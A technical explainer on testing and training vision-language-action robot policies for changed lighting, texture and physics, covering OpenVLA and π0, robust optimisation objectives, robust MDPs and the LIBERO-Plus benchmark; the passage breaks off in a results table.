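# Testing and training vision-language-action robot policies for changed lighting, texture and physics

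## Vision-language-action policies and why changed conditions make them fail

In robotics, a policy is any rule that maps what a robot's sensors record to what the robot does next. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, often together with readings of the robot's joints, and outputs movements for the robot. Engineers build one by taking a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the internet, and training it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. The policy usually works well in conditions close to those recordings, but it can fail when a lamp moves, when someone changes the tablecloth, or when a bottle is fuller than the ones in the recordings. Such a difference between the conditions in the training data and the conditions in use is called distribution shift.

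Google's RT-2 model set the pattern for vision-language-action policies in July 2023. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Google sent the model a camera image and a question, such as what the robot should do to move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift. The model returned a short string of numbers specifying a position, rotation and opening width for the robot's gripper. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new image, and the cycle repeated dozens of times for one task.

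### From an image to a movement

OpenVLA (Kim et al., 2024), an open-weight policy with 7 billion parameters, works in much the same way. It has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, one for each small patch. A small projector network converts those vectors into the format that the language model, Llama 2, uses for words. Llama 2 then reads the image patches and the instruction as one sequence and continues it with an action, given as seven numbers that specify how to shift and turn the gripper and whether to open or close it.

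A language model outputs tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary, so OpenVLA represents movements as tokens. For each of the seven numbers, it divides the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins. If the sideways movement in that range runs from −2.56 to +2.56 centimetres, each bin is 0.2 millimetres wide. The 256 least used tokens in the vocabulary are reassigned to represent the bins. Training then proceeds as for text, with a cross-entropy loss that is low when the network gives high probability to the demonstrator's bin. OpenVLA produces about six actions a second on a good consumer graphics card, which is slow for a robot arm.

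The other common design skips the tokens. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, takes two or three images, the instruction and the joint angles, and outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions produced at once. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, used chunks of 50 actions and ran robots at up to 50 actions a second. A separate set of weights, the action expert, generates the chunk by flow matching. In training, the procedure takes a demonstrated chunk $A$, draws random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mixes the two:

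$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1.$$

The network receives the mixture and the observation, and is trained to output the velocity that carries noise to action, $A - \epsilon$. The loss is the squared distance between its output and that velocity. (The paper gives the difference with the opposite sign, which does not fit its update rule.) At run time there is no demonstrated action, so the policy starts from fresh noise and follows the learned velocity in ten steps. For a one-number action, if the noise is −0.2 and the right action is 0.8, the velocity is 1.0, and ten steps of 0.1 each move the value from −0.2 to 0.8.

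A token policy picks each number from a fixed set of options, one after another, while a flow-matching policy starts with 50 random movements and gradually adjusts them all together into a smooth motion. The two designs are easy to mix. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a version of OpenVLA that replaces the token output with a small network for continuous actions. According to *OpenAI-Platform* (2026), most recent VLA policies use a vision-language model of 2 to 4 billion parameters, with either kind of output. The choice matters for robustness work mainly because it determines the loss function that a training method can use.

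### Learning from demonstrations

Both designs learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the images and the commands. Training then adjusts the network until it reproduces the person's command for each recorded image, without measuring whether the task succeeded.

Pre-training uses very large datasets. Google's staff spent 17 months recording more than 130,000 demonstrations for RT-2 with 13 robots. Kim and colleagues used 970,000 demonstrations from a pool that many laboratories had contributed to, and Black and colleagues used over 10,000 hours of robot data. Fine-tuning adapts the policy to one robot and a handful of tasks, usually with a few dozen to a few hundred demonstrations. Carolina Parada (2026), Google DeepMind's head of robotics, writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that moving the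 company's on-device model to a new two-armed robot typically takes fewer than 200 examples.

Those 200 examples often come from one room with one table and the same lamps. The pre-training data are far more varied, but fine-tuning comes last and can fit the network tightly to a narrow set of images. *OpenVLA* suggests that the fit can be tight even in pre-training. Training ran through the data 27 times, because performance on real robots kept rising until the network chose the right token more than 95% of the time on the training data. *OpenVLA* also had to retrain the vision encoder, although leaving it unchanged might have better preserved the robust features it had learned from the internet.

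Most of the experiments on VLA robustness use a simulated benchmark called LIBERO, in which a robot arm handles household objects. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, designed it for a different purpose, namely to study how a robot that learns tasks one after another carries knowledge from old tasks to new ones. VLA researchers use it more simply. They fine-tune a policy on the benchmark's demonstrations, usually 50 per task, and then run the policy on the same tasks. Four suites of ten tasks are in common use:

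| Suite | What differs between its tasks |
|---|---|
| Spatial | where the objects stand |
| Object | which object the robot must move |
| Goal | what the robot must do with the same objects |
| Long | mixed tasks with several stages |

A rollout is one attempt at a task, from the start to success, failure or the time limit, and the success rate is the share of rollouts that complete the task. The standard test varies the objects' starting positions slightly between rollouts but keeps the lamps, surfaces, camera and physics as they were in the demonstrations. A LIBERO score of 95% therefore measures how well a policy repeats its tasks under familiar conditions, and the same policy could have almost any success rate under a different lamp.

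### Observation shift and dynamics shift

A little notation separates the things that can change. Let $s_t$ be the physical state at step $t$: where the arm and the objects are and how fast they move. The cameras and joint sensors turn that state into an observation, the policy $\pi$ turns the observation and the instruction $\ell$ into an action, and the action turns the state into the next one:

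$$o_t = g(s_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t, \ell), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t).$$

Here $g$ is the observation function and $f$ is the transition function. An observation shift changes what the cameras record, so $g$ changes while $f$ stays the same. A dynamics shift changes $f$, so the same command in the same state produces a different motion.

Lighting is the clearest example of a change that alters the image but not the correct action. When a low afternoon sun throws the gripper's shadow across a mug, thousands of pixels change value, but the mug has not moved, so the command that grasped it at noon would still grasp it. Similarly, laying a checked cloth over a plain wooden table changes most of the image but not the task. A policy that is robust to such changes outputs the same action before and after them.

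If the bottle that the robot has to lift is filled, the first image can still be identical to one from the demonstrations, provided the bottle is opaque. But a command to raise the arm by two centimetres now raises it by only one and a half. The output that worked in the demonstrations may therefore be wrong, and a policy that ignores every change in its input would do badly. Correcting the output requires comparing the command with the resulting motion. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) describes OpenVLA as working from a single current image, with no earlier frames, so the network never receives the difference between the two directly. The policy can respond to the next image, which shows the arm too low, but it has no record of having commanded a larger movement.

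Many changes outside the laboratory are of both kinds at once. A wet table, for example, is shinier and more slippery. The notation still helps because a tester can change $g$ and $f$ separately to find which change caused the failure, and because anyone who claims robustness has to state which versions of $g$ and $f$ the claim covers (the uncertainty set).

### How small errors grow

A changed image can ruin a rollout by causing one small error. If glare shifts one command by a few millimetres, the gripper ends up slightly to the side of every path that a demonstrator took. The next image then shows a state that is not in the demonstrations. The network's output is less reliable there, so a second, larger error becomes more likely, and the arm drifts further from the states covered by its training. Skilled demonstrators make this worse because, as Black and colleagues point out, high-quality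 demonstrations contain few mistakes and so few examples of recovering from them.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell gave this argument its classical form in 2010. Let a task last $T$ steps, and count a cost of at most 1 for each step that goes badly. Let $\epsilon$ be the policy's error rate per step, measured in the states that the demonstrator visits. Then the expected total cost $J$ satisfies

$$J(\text{policy}) \le J(\text{demonstrator}) + \epsilon T^2.$$

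At each of the $T$ steps, the chance of a first error is at most $\epsilon$ on average. In the worst case, the policy never recovers from that error, which adds at most $T$ to the total loss.

With an error rate of 1%, a policy takes at most $0.01 \times 10^2 = 1$ extra bad step in a 10-step task, and at most $0.01 \times 100^2 = 100$, or every step, in a 100-step task. Making the task ten times longer makes the bound a hundred times larger. If errors stayed isolated, the expected number of bad steps would be 0.1 in the shorter task and 1 in the longer one.

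This is an upper bound, and usually a loose one. Counting only the steps that remain after the first error gives about half as much (0.55 and 50.5). More important, many errors are harmless or easy to correct. LIBERO rollouts last up to several hundred steps, a length at which the bound is uninformative, yet good policies complete more than 90% of them. Varied pre-training data help policies correct errors. Black and colleagues combine polished demonstrations with rougher ones so that the policy has some examples of recovery to draw on.

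The bound is still useful for thinking about distribution shift because $\epsilon$ is an error rate under the training conditions. Under a new lamp, the rate may be different from the first step, and measurements made under the old lamp don't limit how high it can go. If the rate rises from 1% to 5%, the chance of at least one error in the first ten steps rises from about 10% to about 40%, assuming for simplicity that errors are independent.

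A policy that outputs actions in chunks of 50 makes two decisions in a 100-step task, whereas OpenVLA makes 100, so drift has fewer chances to compound. But if the robot runs each chunk to its end at 50 actions per second, the policy gets no new image for a full second. A heavy bottle can sag or slip during that time before the policy can respond.

### Shortcuts

Drift explains failures that build up, but some policies go wrong from the first movement, usually because they learned the wrong rule. If the bowl stands about 20 centimetres to the left of the plate in all 50 demonstrations of picking it up, a network can reproduce them by locating the bowl and reaching for it, or by moving 20 centimetres to the left of the plate. Both rules have the same training loss. Similarly, if the target is the only red object in every demonstration, reaching for the red patch fits the data as well as recognising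 the target does.

Machine-learning researchers call such a rule a shortcut. It depends on something that happened to accompany success in the training data, and it fails when that coincidence no longer holds. If the bowl is moved to the right, the arm travels smoothly to the empty spot where the bowl used to be. If a red napkin is on the table, the gripper may close on the napkin. More demonstrations of the same kind do not help, because they contain the same coincidence. The policy needs training data in which position, colour or background varies independently of the right action.

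Pre-training on internet data gives a policy some protection against changed conditions. RT-2 could move a can to a picture of Taylor Swift although she appeared in no robot recording, so the knowledge must have come from the web. But fine-tuning strengthens whichever features predict the demonstrator's commands, and in a narrow data set, accidental features predict them very well. A high LIBERO score doesn't show which features a policy relies on, because the standard test keeps nearly all the accidental ones in place. Only deliberately changing the scene can show this, and tests with fixed sets of such changes have found large drops in performance.

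### Where VLA policies stand in late 2026

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) called it the company's most capable VLA model and listed reliability among the improvements. The main evidence comes from car production lines in Hungary and Germany. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot there took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each vehicle needed, and that DeepMind gives its success rate as 96%. In laboratory tests on more than 200 tasks, success rates were 30% to 100% higher than for earlier versions.

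A success rate that doubles cannot have started above 50%, so the previous model failed at least half the time on some of these tasks. DeepMind published neither the number of trials nor the length of the task behind the 96% figure, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The meaning of that figure also depends on what counts as one trial. If one trial is one bracket, and the robot corrects no mistakes, it completes a tray of ten about two times in three. If one trial is a whole tray of ten, the robot places more than 99% of single brackets correctly.

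DeepMind's staff do not describe the problem as solved. Kanishka Rao, a director at the company, said the last 4% would be hard to close, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, and Parada said developers must choose between top accuracy in specific scenarios and a broad range of tasks. The model runs on cloud servers, so its commands arrive with a delay, and a change in that delay is a dynamics shift.

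Other robot policies have also quickly become able to do a wider range of tasks. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports one general model that folds laundry, makes espresso and builds boxes with success rates similar to those of models specialised for each job. The model also got partway through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it had no demonstrations for, when given only a one-line instruction.

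Gemini Robotics 2.5 is available only to DeepMind's partners, and Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models through a test version of a paid or waitlisted service only in October 2026.

Most published robustness tests therefore use OpenVLA, π0 or its successor π0.5, which are older policies whose weights anyone can download. Construction Physics, an engineering newsletter, describes π0.5 as widely used but no longer its developer's most advanced model.

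## Writing down the range of conditions the policy must withstand

The first step in making a policy robust, or in checking a claim that it is robust, is to write down the uncertainty set, which is the list of conditions that may change and by how much. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides the set into changes to the instruction, to the observation, to the action after the policy has output it, and to the environment. A usable entry includes a variable, a range and a unit. For example, "different lighting" is too vague to test, but "one lamp of 800 lumens, anywhere on a half-circle 1.5 metres above the table" is specific enough for two laboratories to run the same trials.

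### Which changes should alter the action

Each entry also needs a note on whether the condition changes the right action. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) bases its tests on this distinction. If a tester adds an object well away from the arm's path, the trajectory should stay roughly the same, and if the tester moves the target, the trajectory should bend towards the new position. Both tests compare two runs of the same policy, so the tester does not have to specify the correct trajectory in advance, which is hard to do for a robot arm.

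Most changes in lighting and texture should make no difference to how the robot acts, but there are exceptions. If a new texture makes a plastic cup look like glass, a gentler grip may be the right response. Coloured light can make a blue block and a green block look alike, and then the image no longer contains the information the instruction depends on. A practical check is to have a person try to steer the robot through the task using only its camera images. If the person can't do it, a policy with the same cameras probably couldn't withstand the condition either.

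Task completion is the fair measure of a policy under dynamics shifts, such as a heavier bottle. Counting every change of trajectory as a fault would penalise the policy for adapting.

### Ranges from measurements at the site

Suppose a robot packs bottles into trays at a table near a window. Its owner could measure most of the relevant ranges in a few weeks with cheap instruments. The values below are invented.

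| Variable | Range found | How to measure it | Does the right command change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness at the table | 150 to 2,000 lux | Light meter, logged for several weeks | No |
| Colour of the light | 2,700 to 6,500 kelvin | Colour meter | No |
| Mass of a bottle | 0.3 to 1.1 kg | Scales | Yes |
| Friction between tray and table | 0.3 to 0.7 | Tilt the table top until the tray slides | Yes, when the robot pushes the tray |
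| Delay of the controller | 20 to 90 ms | Time stamps in the robot's log | Yes |

The tilt test works because the friction coefficient equals the tangent of the angle at which the tray starts to slide, which is about 17° for a coefficient of 0.3 and 35° for 0.7.

Measured ranges are usually a little too narrow, so it is sensible to add some margin. If the owner weighs 99 bottles picked at random, there is a 2 in 100 chance that the next one is lighter or heavier than all of them. The problem is worse for light, because readings taken a minute apart are nearly identical and a log from June contains no low winter sun. It also helps to know how likely the chosen set is to contain the true conditions, because the guarantee on the policy's performance holds with at least that probability. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) sets the argument as an exercise. If a set built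 from random data contains the true dynamics with 95% probability, then a policy optimised against the worst case in the set does at least as well as its computed worst case with at least 95% probability.

If the ranges are too narrow, they leave out conditions the robot will meet, and testing inside them won't reveal whether the policy fails there. Ranges that are too wide also cause problems. A policy trained for bottles of up to 5 kg may grip and lift everything slowly, even though no bottle that heavy ever arrives. And if the brightness range includes complete darkness, every policy that relies on its cameras will have a worst-case failure rate of 100%, so that rate can't be used to distinguish good policies from bad ones.

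### Balls, boxes and sets of distributions

The simplest uncertainty set to write down is a norm ball, which contains every small change $\delta$ to an image or an action:

$$\{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le r\}.$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures the size of the change, and $r$ is the largest size allowed. With the maximum norm and $r = 8$, every colour value in an image (on the usual scale from 0 to 255) may change by at most 8, which people barely notice. For actions, even a small $r$ can be severe. Guo and colleagues found that action noise of 2.5% of the maximum cut π0's success rate to 52.4%, and noise of 5% cut it to zero.

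A computer can search norm balls efficiently using the network's gradients, and adversarial training relies on this. But norm balls describe lighting poorly. A shadow can lower a pixel's value from 200 to 90, far outside the ball, and most images inside the ball contain a fine speckle that no lamp could produce.

A box of physical parameters describes lighting better than a pixel radius does. It gives each parameter (the lamp's position, its hue, the friction, the load) a lower and an upper limit, and a simulator can turn any point in the box into a scene. The table above is such a box with five dimensions. People who run the site can read these limits and dispute them, which they can't do with a pixel radius. The box's main fault is that it treats the parameters as unrelated, so it also includes tabletops that look dry but are as slippery as wet ones. A box with ten parameters has 1,024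 corners, and testing all of them could still miss the worst point, because glare may be strongest at an angle in the middle of the range.

Unlike a ball or a box, a set of probability distributions records how often each condition occurs. The owner starts with an expected distribution $p$, such as the shares of working time under each kind of light, and includes every distribution $q$ within some distance of it. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) names two central questions for this approach: how to find the worst distribution in the set and how large to make it.

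The choice of distance matters as much as the size. *3D-Learning* (2026) compares two common distances. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares probabilities as ratios, so lighting with probability zero in the data also has probability zero in every distribution in the set. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability must move between conditions, so the set can include conditions missing from the data. But the usual methods for solving the resulting problem assume a convex loss, which has no false minima, and the losses of deep networks aren't convex.

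### Average, worst-case and distributionally robust loss

Let $L(\theta, \xi)$ be the loss of a policy with weights $\theta$ in condition $\xi$. With $\Xi$ for the set of conditions and $\mathcal{Q}$ for the set of distributions, the three objectives are

$$\text{average: } \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\,[L(\theta,\xi)]$$

$$\text{worst case: } \min_\theta \; \max_{\xi \in \Xi} \; L(\theta,\xi)$$

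$$\text{distributionally robust: } \min_\theta \; \max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim q}\,[L(\theta,\xi)].$$

The average loss and the worst-case loss are extreme cases of the distributionally robust loss. It equals the average loss if $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the expected distribution. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution on $\Xi$, the worst one puts all its weight on the most harmful condition, so the loss equals the worst-case loss.

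At the packing table, suppose a policy fails in 5% of rollouts under the ceiling lamps, 10% in overcast daylight, 30% when the sun falls on the table and 80% when low sun shines into the camera. These conditions take up 60%, 25%, 13% and 2% of the time. Using the failure rate as the loss, the average is

$$0.60 \times 5 + 0.25 \times 10 + 0.13 \times 30 + 0.02 \times 80 = 11\%,$$

and the worst case is 80%. For a distributionally robust figure, suppose the owner thinks the shares of time could be wrong by up to ten percentage points in total. The worst such error takes ten points from the ceiling lamps and gives them to the low sun. That adds $0.10 \times (80 - 5) = 7.5$ points, for a loss of 18.5%.

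Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is another compromise between the average and the worst case. It is the mean loss over the worst fraction of cases, here the worst tenth. The low sun fills 2 of those 10 percentage points and the sun on the table fills the other 8, so CVaR is $(2 \times 80 + 8 \times 30)/10 = 40\%$. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) gives the general formula, for a cost $c$ and a level $\beta$ (0.9 for the worst tenth):

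$$\text{CVaR}_\beta = \min_\eta \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{1-\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, c-\eta)\big] \right\}.$$

The best $\eta$ is the value at risk, the cost that marks the start of the worst tenth. Here it is 30%, and only the low sun has a higher cost, so the formula again gives $30 + 10 \times 0.02 \times 50 = 40$. CVaR is also a distributionally robust loss, whose set $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution that makes no condition more than ten times as likely as expected.

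This calculation has to use each condition's failure rate, not the outcomes of individual rollouts. Because 11% of rollouts fail, the worst tenth are all failures, so CVaR over rollouts would be 100%.

The choice of criterion can decide which policy the owner installs. Let the policy above be A, and add two alternatives:

| Failure rate | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling lamps (60% of the time) | 5% | 8% | 20% |
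| Overcast daylight (25%) | 10% | 12% | 20% |
| Sun on the table (13%) | 30% | 20% | 35% |
| Low sun into the camera (2%) | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Average | **11%** | 12% | 22% |
| Worst tenth (CVaR) | 40% | **32%** | 36% |
| Worst condition | 80% | 80% | **40%** |

Policy A has the best average, B the best CVaR and C the best worst case. In 1,000 rollouts, C prevents 8 of A's failures under the low sun but adds about 120 elsewhere. A is therefore the better choice unless a failure under the low sun is more than about 15 times as harmful as an ordinary one, perhaps because people stand near the robot at that hour. C would also have a lower average failure rate than A if the low sun took up more than about 24% of the time instead of the assumed 2%, which is conceivable in a winter month.

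The choice among the three criteria doesn't matter if one policy is best in every condition, because all three then select it. Such a policy may often be achievable under observation shifts, since a large network can in principle learn to output the same action in every light. Dynamics shifts more often force a trade-off between conditions. If the network cannot tell a full bottle from an empty one, it has to output the same lift for both.

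### What domain randomisation optimises

Domain randomisation is the most common way to train for varied conditions, and it uses the average loss. The engineer chooses ranges, the simulator draws a new condition from them for each rollout, and training maximises the mean return. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) gives friction as a typical case. An engineer who can't measure it precisely trains the policy on a wide range of values, usually drawn uniformly.

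The hope is that a model trained on enough variety in simulation will treat the real world as one more variation. In 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues used the method to train an object detector on simulated images with random textures and lighting, and it then worked on real camera images. Others applied the method to physics. *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (2019) describes a policy that learned to push objects in simulation under random masses and damping, then pushed objects with a real robot. In 2018, OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a block between its fingers by randomising both appearance and physics.

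An average weights each condition by its probability. The low sun accounts for only 1.6 points of policy A's average failure rate of 11%. Cutting the failure rate under the ceiling lamps from 5% to 2% would lower the average by 1.8 points, more than eliminating every failure under the low sun would. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) calls this weighting unacceptable where safety or regulation requires good performance in conditions that have little weight in the average and that nobody can validate well enough.

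The engineer can change the weights by changing the sampling. If the simulator draws the four lighting conditions equally often, the averages become 31% for A, 30% for B and 29% for C, so the policy with the worst average in use has the best average in training. For this reason, *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* treats the choice of distribution as an optimisation problem. Uniform sampling also rarely produces combinations of extreme values. When the simulator draws five parameters independently, all five fall in the top tenth of their ranges in one rollout out of 100,000.

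### Robust Markov decision processes

So far each condition has stayed fixed for a whole rollout and had a single failure rate. Physics acts at every step, and a robust Markov decision process models its effect on each transition. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, rewards and a transition kernel $P$, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. In the robust version, $P$ can be any kernel in an uncertainty set. By convention, an adversary called nature picks the kernel that is worst for the policy.

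Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, start from a nominal kernel, such as the one in the simulator. For each state $s$ and action $a$ they allow every next-state distribution within a distance $\sigma$ of the nominal one. Call that set $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$. The best value $V(s)$ that a policy can guarantee from state $s$ then satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

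$$V(s) = \max_a \left[ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{P \in\, \mathcal{U}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,V(s') \right],$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. It is the ordinary Bellman equation with one addition, the minimum over next-state distributions. An algorithm can start with a guess for $V$, apply the right-hand side to every state, and repeat until the values settle.

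The minimum splits up this way only because the worst case can be chosen separately for each state and action, an assumption called rectangularity. A weaker version requires separate choices for each state but not for each action. Without such structure, the worst choice in one state depends on the choices in all the others. Grand-Clément proves that even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy is then NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every problem. Chi and colleagues say they decouple the uncertainty to keep the problem tractable.

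Rectangularity makes the guarantee pessimistic because it ignores the fact that real physical parameters stay the same from one state to the next. A bottle has the same mass when the robot lifts it and when the robot puts it down. Suppose a policy fails to lift 10% of heavy bottles and 2% of light ones, and knocks over 2% of heavy bottles and 10% of light ones when setting them down. For either bottle, the chance of completing both stages is $0.90 \times 0.98 = 88\%$. Under rectangularity, the worst case can be a bottle that is heavy when lifted and light when set down, and the chance falls to $0.90 \times 0.90 = 81\%$. Over five bottles in a row, the chance is 53% with constant masses and 35% under rectangularity. The lower figure is still a valid guarantee, since the real bottles are among the cases considered, but the owner might reject a policy that is good enough.

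*Robust Markov Decision Process: Beyond Rectangularity* (2018) evaluated one policy against two uncertainty sets with the same budget. The first set allowed a separate worst case in each state, while in the second the states shared a few underlying factors. In the paper's example, the worst-case reward was 9% to 12% lower under the first set. Another remedy, which Grand-Clément calls "lightning does not strike twice", allows only a fixed number of departures from the nominal kernel. This suits one-off events such as a slip or a knock, but not a constant such as mass.

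Assuming rectangularity also hides the value of memory. When a parameter stays the same throughout, a policy can infer it from early steps and use it later. For example, a robot could learn a bottle's weight from the first lift. Grand-Clément gives an example in which a policy that does this beats every policy without memory. But under the usual rectangular assumptions (each state's set of kernels is also closed and convex), some policy without memory is always optimal. Someone who relied on that model might conclude that OpenVLA, which works from a single image, loses nothing by ignoring the past.

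The exact methods also need a finite list of states, which is impractical for a VLA policy because it works from camera images. Robust Markov decision processes are therefore useful here mainly for identifying assumptions, especially whether the physics may change from step to step or only between rollouts.

### Weighting groups, and what researchers have tried on VLA policies

Group-based robust optimisation is easier to apply to a large network. It sorts the training data into groups, for example by lighting condition, and minimises the loss of the worst group:

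$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\alpha} \; \sum_i \alpha_i L_i(\theta), \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1.$$

Here $L_i$ is the average loss in group $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its weight. Training alternates between adjusting the network to reduce the weighted loss and updating the weights. The weight update multiplies each weight by $e^{\eta L_i}$, with a small step size $\eta$, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the four lighting groups start with equal weights and the losses equal policy A's failure rates, one unusually large step with $\eta = 1$ raises the low-sun group's weight from 25% to 39%.

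This method has trouble with robot data, because a high loss can mean bad data instead of a hard condition. Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Re-Mix* with two groups of recordings, replacing the actions in one group with random noise. Robust training put 94% of the weight on the noise when the two groups' actions had different spreads, and 16% after the researchers rescaled each group's actions to the same mean and spread.

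They also replaced the loss with the excess loss, which is the policy's loss minus that of a reference model trained in the ordinary way. *ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026) gives an example with two groups. In the noisy group, the policy and the reference both have a loss of 0.90, which can't be reduced. In the learnable group, the policy's loss is 0.60 and the reference's is 0.50. Plain worst-case weighting favours the noisy group because its loss is higher, but weighting by excess loss favours the learnable group, since its excess loss is 0.10 and the noisy group's is 0.

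As of early December 2026, no published work appears to have trained a large VLA policy directly on a distributionally robust loss over lighting, texture or physics. *ProMix* comes closest. Sima and colleagues divided 9,500 real robot recordings into seven groups by robot and task, and ran the robust optimisation on a small network with 15 million trainable parameters. They then used the resulting group weights, unchanged, to train larger policies on an ordinary weighted average loss. With a policy of 50 million parameters, the average success rate rose from 68.4% under equal weights to 76.2%, and the worst group's rate rose from 51.4% to 68.5%. Without the reference model, the worst group reached only 54.2%. The group weights also helped the much larger OpenVLA, but OpenVLA was never trained against a worst case, and the groups did not represent lighting or physical conditions.

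Other robustness methods for VLA policies use different objectives. Guo and colleagues train against the worst action noise in a norm ball but define robustness as an average over their uncertainty set. Zhang and colleagues' *RobustVLA* (2025), an unrelated method with the same name as Guo and colleagues' method, penalises sensitivity and abrupt changes in the output. *STRONG-VLA* (2026) keeps the ordinary supervised loss and changes the mix of clean and perturbed inputs in two stages.

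The component methods exist outside VLA research. In *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026) demonstrate distributionally robust imitation on a drone that has to avoid unsafe regions. *Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a CVaR objective to fine-tune flow models, the type of generator that π0 uses for its actions, though not for robots.

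Small data sets are probably one obstacle. If the sun is low 2% of the time, a fine-tuning set of 50 demonstrations contains about one with low sun, and giving it ten times the weight mostly teaches the network to memorise it. Hejna and colleagues point out that large policies often reach almost zero training loss on every example. All the groups then look equally easy, and the weights no longer show where the policy needs to improve. They therefore stopped training the reference model before it overfitted any group, which they checked on held-out demonstrations.

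## Running a fixed set of perturbations

Once a tester has written down what may change, the simplest test is a fixed list of altered scenes that every policy attempts. One widely used list, LIBERO-Plus, alters the 40 standard LIBERO tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the list was built and how ten policies performed under the same kinds of change.

### What LIBERO-Plus changes

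Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 task variants, 500 for each combination of the four suites and seven factors. They ran several existing policies on them, removed the variants that all or most of the policies solved, and evened out the mix of components within each factor. That left 10,030 variants, each changing a single factor.

| Factor | What changes | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights, shadows | 1,142 |
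| Background texture | Walls and scenery, tabletop or floor | 1,076 |
| Camera | Distance, position and angle of the third-person camera | 1,599 |
| Starting pose | Joint angles of the arm at the start | 1,550 |
| Layout | Extra objects, or a moved target | 1,525 |
| Instruction | Three kinds of rewording | 1,537 |
| Sensor noise | Three kinds of camera blur, fog, textured glass | 1,601 |

The paper counts 21 components within these factors, although its supplement describes only 20. Light has four:

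- The diffuse colour is the colour of the light that surfaces scatter evenly. Setting it to pure red makes every object look reddish.
- The direction of the main light source determines which sides of the objects are bright.
- The specular setting controls the strength of highlights, such as the bright spot on a metal pot.
- A switch turns the shadows of the arm and the objects on or off.

The texture perturbation has two components. One uses a collection of 950 textures to change the scenery, for example from a painted wall to bricks. The other changes the surface of the table or floor. Neither changes the surfaces of the objects the robot handles.

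These settings are values in the simulator's scene files and aren't given in lux or kelvin, so the owner of the packing table in the previous section couldn't tell how much of the measured range they cover. The list also doesn't include a flickering lamp or sun shining into the lens. None of the factors changes the physics. The starting-pose factor moves the arm before the task begins, but the same command still produces the same motion.

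The benchmark also sorts its variants into five difficulty levels, using the results of four policies: OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-FAST (a version of π0 that outputs tokens) and UniVLA. Variants that all four solved are level 1, those that three solved are level 2, and so on to level 5, which none solved. The levels therefore don't measure the size of the change, since a slight change of shading can be level 5 if the task is hard. By definition, the four policies scored 100% at level 1 and 0% at level 5 in the runs that set the levels, so comparing them with a newer policy at level 5 is unfair to them. *LIBERO-X* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) criticises the method as open to bias and hard to interpret. The levels still partly indicate how difficult a variant is for other policies. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports that its policy's success rate fell from 80.4% at level 1 to 53.3% at level 5.

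An evaluator first measures a trained policy's success rate on the unchanged tasks, then runs one rollout on each variant. The total score is the share of all 10,030 rollouts that succeed, so, as *REKI* (2026) notes, factors with more variants count for more. Light and texture together make up only 22% of the total, so a policy can score well overall while doing badly on both. Someone who cares only about light and texture can run just those 2,218 variants. One rollout per variant is enough for a fairly stable average over a factor. When *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) repeated the test with three random seeds, the reported spread for each factor was below two percentage points for π0.5 and three other policies.

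### Results by factor

Before assembling the final benchmark, Fei and colleagues ran a single-factor study on ten policies. OpenVLA-OFT is the version of OpenVLA with continuous outputs, and it adds a second camera on the robot's wrist. The last row of the table is the average over all ten policies, including those not shown.

| Success rate | Unchanged | Light | Texture | Camera | Starting pose |
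|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 4.4% | 25.3% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 85.8% | 92.4% | 59.7% | 37.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 68.2% | 92.5% | 16.8% | 43.7% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 15.8% | 6.6% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 73.0% | 67.7% | 66.4% | 24.8% |
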